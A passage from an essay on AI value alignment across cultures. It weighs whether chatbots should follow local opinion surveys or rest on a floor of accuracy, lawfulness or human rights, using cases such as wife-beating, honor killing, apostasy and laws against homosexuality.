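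The floor includes neither equality nor bodily safety, which matters in the case of wife-beating. Kazeev and Phan measure success by the user's goal. Competent advice to the client in Manila would help her avoid another beating, but if her husband asked how to make her obey, advice that frightened her into obeying would also succeed. An accurate model would have to tell him that violence injures and traumatises people, but he could reply that he accepts that harm. Kazeev and Phan consider it legitimate for local values to settle the choice between contested goals, so the answer again depends on the survey.

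A standard of lawfulness would rule out representing support for violence against wives in the Philippines, where a 2004 law punishes such violence. But Iraq's penal code treats a husband's punishment of his wife, within limits set by law or custom, as the exercise of a right.

Kazeev and Phan widen this gap when they write that gender roles have no external benchmark and "must be aggregated", so that only people's preferences can settle them. That would leave a husband's authority over his wife open to local adaptation. Yet they also say that a model breaches the floor if it reproduces the exact frequency of misogyny in a population, and they want the rejection of domestic violence to be non-negotiable. Neither conclusion follows from accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness alone.

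The floor handles honor killing better. Murder is a crime even where courts punish it lightly, and Kazeev and Phan rule out helping with intimidation. A law with shorter sentences for men who kill female relatives also arguably fails their standard of impartial rules. Still, the floor gives a model reason to tell the brother only that killing his sister would be illegal, not that it would be wrong.

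Apostasy raises the question of what lawfulness requires when the law orders that apostates be killed. Kazeev and Phan distinguish the rule of law from the justice of particular statutes. They want to protect a system in which officials apply known rules to everyone, without favouritism or arbitrary power. A model that respects such a system doesn't have to obey every statute or carry out every lawful request.

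The floor doesn't require a model to help the Taliban find converts, but it doesn't clearly forbid this either. A court that executed every convert, rich or poor, under a published code would be applying its rules predictably. Kazeev and Phan address unjust statutes separately, but they mainly discuss laws that force a model to lie or leave things out. They also say a model shouldn't help people "evade legitimate adjudication". Whether a model may advise a convert in Kabul on hiding therefore depends on whether a Taliban court is legitimate, which can't be determined from how predictably the court applies its rules.

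Their rules about compelled speech are more useful for questions about homosexuality. If a law requires silence, they want the developer to read it as narrowly as possible and tell users about the restriction. If a law requires a false statement, the model should decline to discuss the topic where it legally can. If the law doesn't allow even that, the developer has to obey or leave the market. Under Uganda's ban on promoting homosexuality, a model could at least warn the father in Kampala that the law limits what it may tell him. An accurate model also couldn't tell him that his son is ill, since the World Health Organization removed homosexuality from its list of diseases in 1990. But a standard of accuracy can't settle whether homosexuality is a sin or should be a crime.

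These gaps have a common cause. Kazeev and Phan defend their floor as "an objectivity of means, not of ends", because almost any goal requires accurate facts, honest reports and predictable rules. A religious police force needs them too, including an accurate list of names to hunt converts. Kazeev and Phan would keep existing safety rules against lawful but harmful replies, but in the hardest cases most of the limits would have to come from those rules, which would then need their own justification.

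### A floor of rights

A rights floor specifies what it protects. The table shows how the Universal Declaration of Human Rights applies to each case and where states disagree or other texts differ.

| Practice | Rights it violates (article) | Dissent |
|---|---|---|
| A husband beats his wife | Security of person (3), freedom from cruel or degrading treatment (5), equal rights in marriage (16) | Iraq's penal code permits "punishment"; several states reject equality in marriage where it conflicts with sharia |
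| Relatives kill a woman for honor | Life (3), equal protection of the law (7) | No regional charter permits it, but some penal codes reduce the sentence |
| A state executes people who leave Islam | Life (3), freedom to change religion (18) | The African, Arab and ASEAN texts omit the freedom to change religion |
| A state prosecutes same-sex acts | Privacy (12) and equality before the law (7), as UN bodies now interpret them | 65 states have such laws |

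All of these articles fall between 3 and 21, which Samway and colleagues describe as mostly rights against interference. Gabriel notes that such rights have much wider support than rights to goods and services, so the four cases involve the rights on which consensus is most likely. Support for these rights is still uneven. Many governments defend laws against homosexuality, though none defends honor killing as a right.

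The text on religion has weakened over time. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the 1966 treaty that turned much of the Declaration into binding law, protects the freedom "to have or to adopt" a religion, after some Muslim states objected to the word "change". In 1990 the Organisation of the Islamic Conference adopted the Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam, which made all its rights subject to sharia. A developer who used only the Cairo Declaration would have no firm basis for protecting converts.

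How far fixed standards protect gay people depends on interpretation. Many of the governments that approved the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, including Britain's, punished sex between men, so they can't have thought the Declaration forbade this. The protection comes from later readings by bodies such as the Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 experts. At the United Nations in 2008, 66 states backed a statement against criminalization and nearly 60 backed an opposing statement. But regional bodies don't simply follow the states in their region. In 2014 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights condemned violence against people because of their sexual orientation, although most African states then had laws against gay sex.

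Gabriel worries that human rights mainly govern how states treat people, which makes it unclear how they apply to an AI. The same doubt arises about private individuals, such as husbands and brothers. But Article 30 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights denies any "State, group or person" the right to destroy the rights of others. In 1992 the UN committee on discrimination against women also held that states can be responsible for private violence if they fail to prevent or punish it. A rule against an AI endorsing such violence is consistent with this understanding of human rights.

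A ban on endorsing violations still offers little protection. A model that gives as little information as Jais would comply with the ban without making the woman in Amman any safer. To help her, the model needs a positive duty to give people information that could protect them. Gabriel points out that such duties give designers more guidance, but there is less agreement about them.

A rights floor also permits answers that many of its supporters would dislike. The Turkish model could still tell the father in Izmir that homosexuality is immoral, though it couldn't recommend prosecuting his son.

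### What is left for representation

Suppose a developer puts a rights floor under a model for Iraq, so that it always answers that a husband may never beat his wife. The model would give this answer whether the next survey found that 90% of Iraqis agreed or only 10%. Iraqi opinion therefore plays no part in producing the answer, even if most Iraqis share it. Representation can't justify the model's values on this question, so the developer must instead argue that the right exists, that Iraq has promised to respect it, or that people would accept it under fair conditions.

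This is the main criticism of any floor, and it is correct about the cases the floor decides. It is awkward for supporters of representation because much of their case rests on distrust of developers' values. If a developer may overrule Iraqis about wives, a critic can ask why it may not also overrule Russians who put a strong economy before democracy. Kazeev and Phan accept the criticism. They want developers to treat the floor as the primary commitment and admit that it excludes many real preferences, instead of presenting it as a safety exception to a representative system.

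Supporters can reply that representation still governs everything above the floor, much as voters under a constitution still decide about taxes, schools and roads when a court strikes down a law that violates a basic right. A model could follow local opinion on whether grown children should live with their parents, how much a person owes to elderly relatives, and how bluntly to criticise a boss, without violating anyone's rights. Kazeev and Phan agree that career advice which assumes American individualism may be bad advice elsewhere. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) presents human rights as a baseline on which designers can build for particular contexts.

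There are many such questions. Even the judges in Zhou's study, who counted a preference for male breadwinners as a violation, flagged only about one in seven model answers. But the number of questions is a poor guide to their importance, since a woman who asks a chatbot about family customs a hundred times may ask about her husband's violence only once.

How far a model can still represent public opinion also depends on which rights the developer includes in the floor. The Declaration forbids discrimination in the right to work, so a floor built on all its articles would stop a model from telling a Zimbabwean shop owner to favour men. Its guarantee of equal rights in marriage would also stop the model from endorsing many traditional and religious family laws. The developer would then be overruling large majorities on matters that involve no violence. A narrower floor could protect only life,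 bodily safety and freedom from punishment for one's beliefs or private conduct. It would cover all four cases and leave more to local opinion, but it would also let a model advise the shop owner to dismiss a woman because of her sex. A developer can't use surveys to decide which floor to choose, because the floor determines when to disregard survey results.

The comparison with constitutions also has a weakness. People can amend a constitution, and their representatives often wrote it, but Iraqis didn't adopt OpenAI's rules and can't vote to change them. Kazeev and Phan suggest publishing each version of a floor with its reasons and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. That would make developers more accountable, though they would still make the final decision unless an outside body could overrule them.

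### Whether the floor is Western

Critics also say that a rights floor replaces local values with Western ones under a universal name. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence they offer comes from within a tradition, but reply that factual claims are tested against reality in the same way everywhere. That reply supports a standard of accuracy but not a rights floor, because no measurement shows that a convert has a right to live, so the defence of rights has to rely partly on who has accepted them.

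The drafters of the Universal Declaration were more varied than the charge implies. Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the commission, but the Chinese diplomat Peng Chun Chang and the Lebanese philosopher Charles Malik were among its most influential members. Hansa Mehta of India had "all men" changed to "all human beings" in Article 1. Shaista Ikramullah of Pakistan argued for equal rights in marriage as a way to combat child marriage. In the General Assembly, 48 states voted in favour, including Afghanistan, Egypt, Iraq, Pakistan and Turkey. None voted against and eight abstained.

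This evidence has limits. Chang and Malik both had American doctorates. Only four African states belonged to the United Nations in 1948, and one of them, South Africa, was introducing apartheid and abstained. Most people under European imperial rule had no vote.

Later treaties are less open to that complaint, because states joined them after independence. Afghanistan, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Pakistan and Uganda are all parties to the 1966 covenant and to the 1979 convention on discrimination against women, which the United States has never ratified. But Egypt, Iraq and Jordan made reservations to the convention's article on equality in marriage, and Malaysia never joined the covenant. Governments also sign treaties for aid or reputation, and several of these governments were dictatorships. So although ratification is good evidence that a state has accepted a standard by which others may judge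 it, it is weak evidence of what the state's people believe.

People in these countries have defended the same rights, often at great risk. In Jordan, campaigners against lenient sentences for honor killings collected about 15,000 signatures in 1999, after years of reporting by the journalist Rana Husseini. In Uganda, a member of parliament and a law professor were among those who challenged the Anti-Homosexuality Act in court, but the court upheld most of it in 2024. Sudan hanged the religious reformer Mahmoud Mohamed Taha for apostasy in 1985. Taha's student Abdullahi An-Na'im argued in *Toward an Islamic Reformation* (1990) that Muslims could support human rights from within their own tradition. Sudan abolished the death penalty for apostasy in 2020.

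A critic can fairly answer that almost any idea has some local supporters, and that a few reformers don't speak for a nation. In Egypt, only one Muslim in ten opposed executing apostates. But the charge was that these rights are foreign to the people concerned, and Taha's death is hard to reconcile with that. A rights floor is more accurately described as taking one side in a local dispute, usually the weaker side. It would give most Egyptian Muslims an assistant that disagrees with them about apostates, but it would spare converts an assistant that supports their execution.
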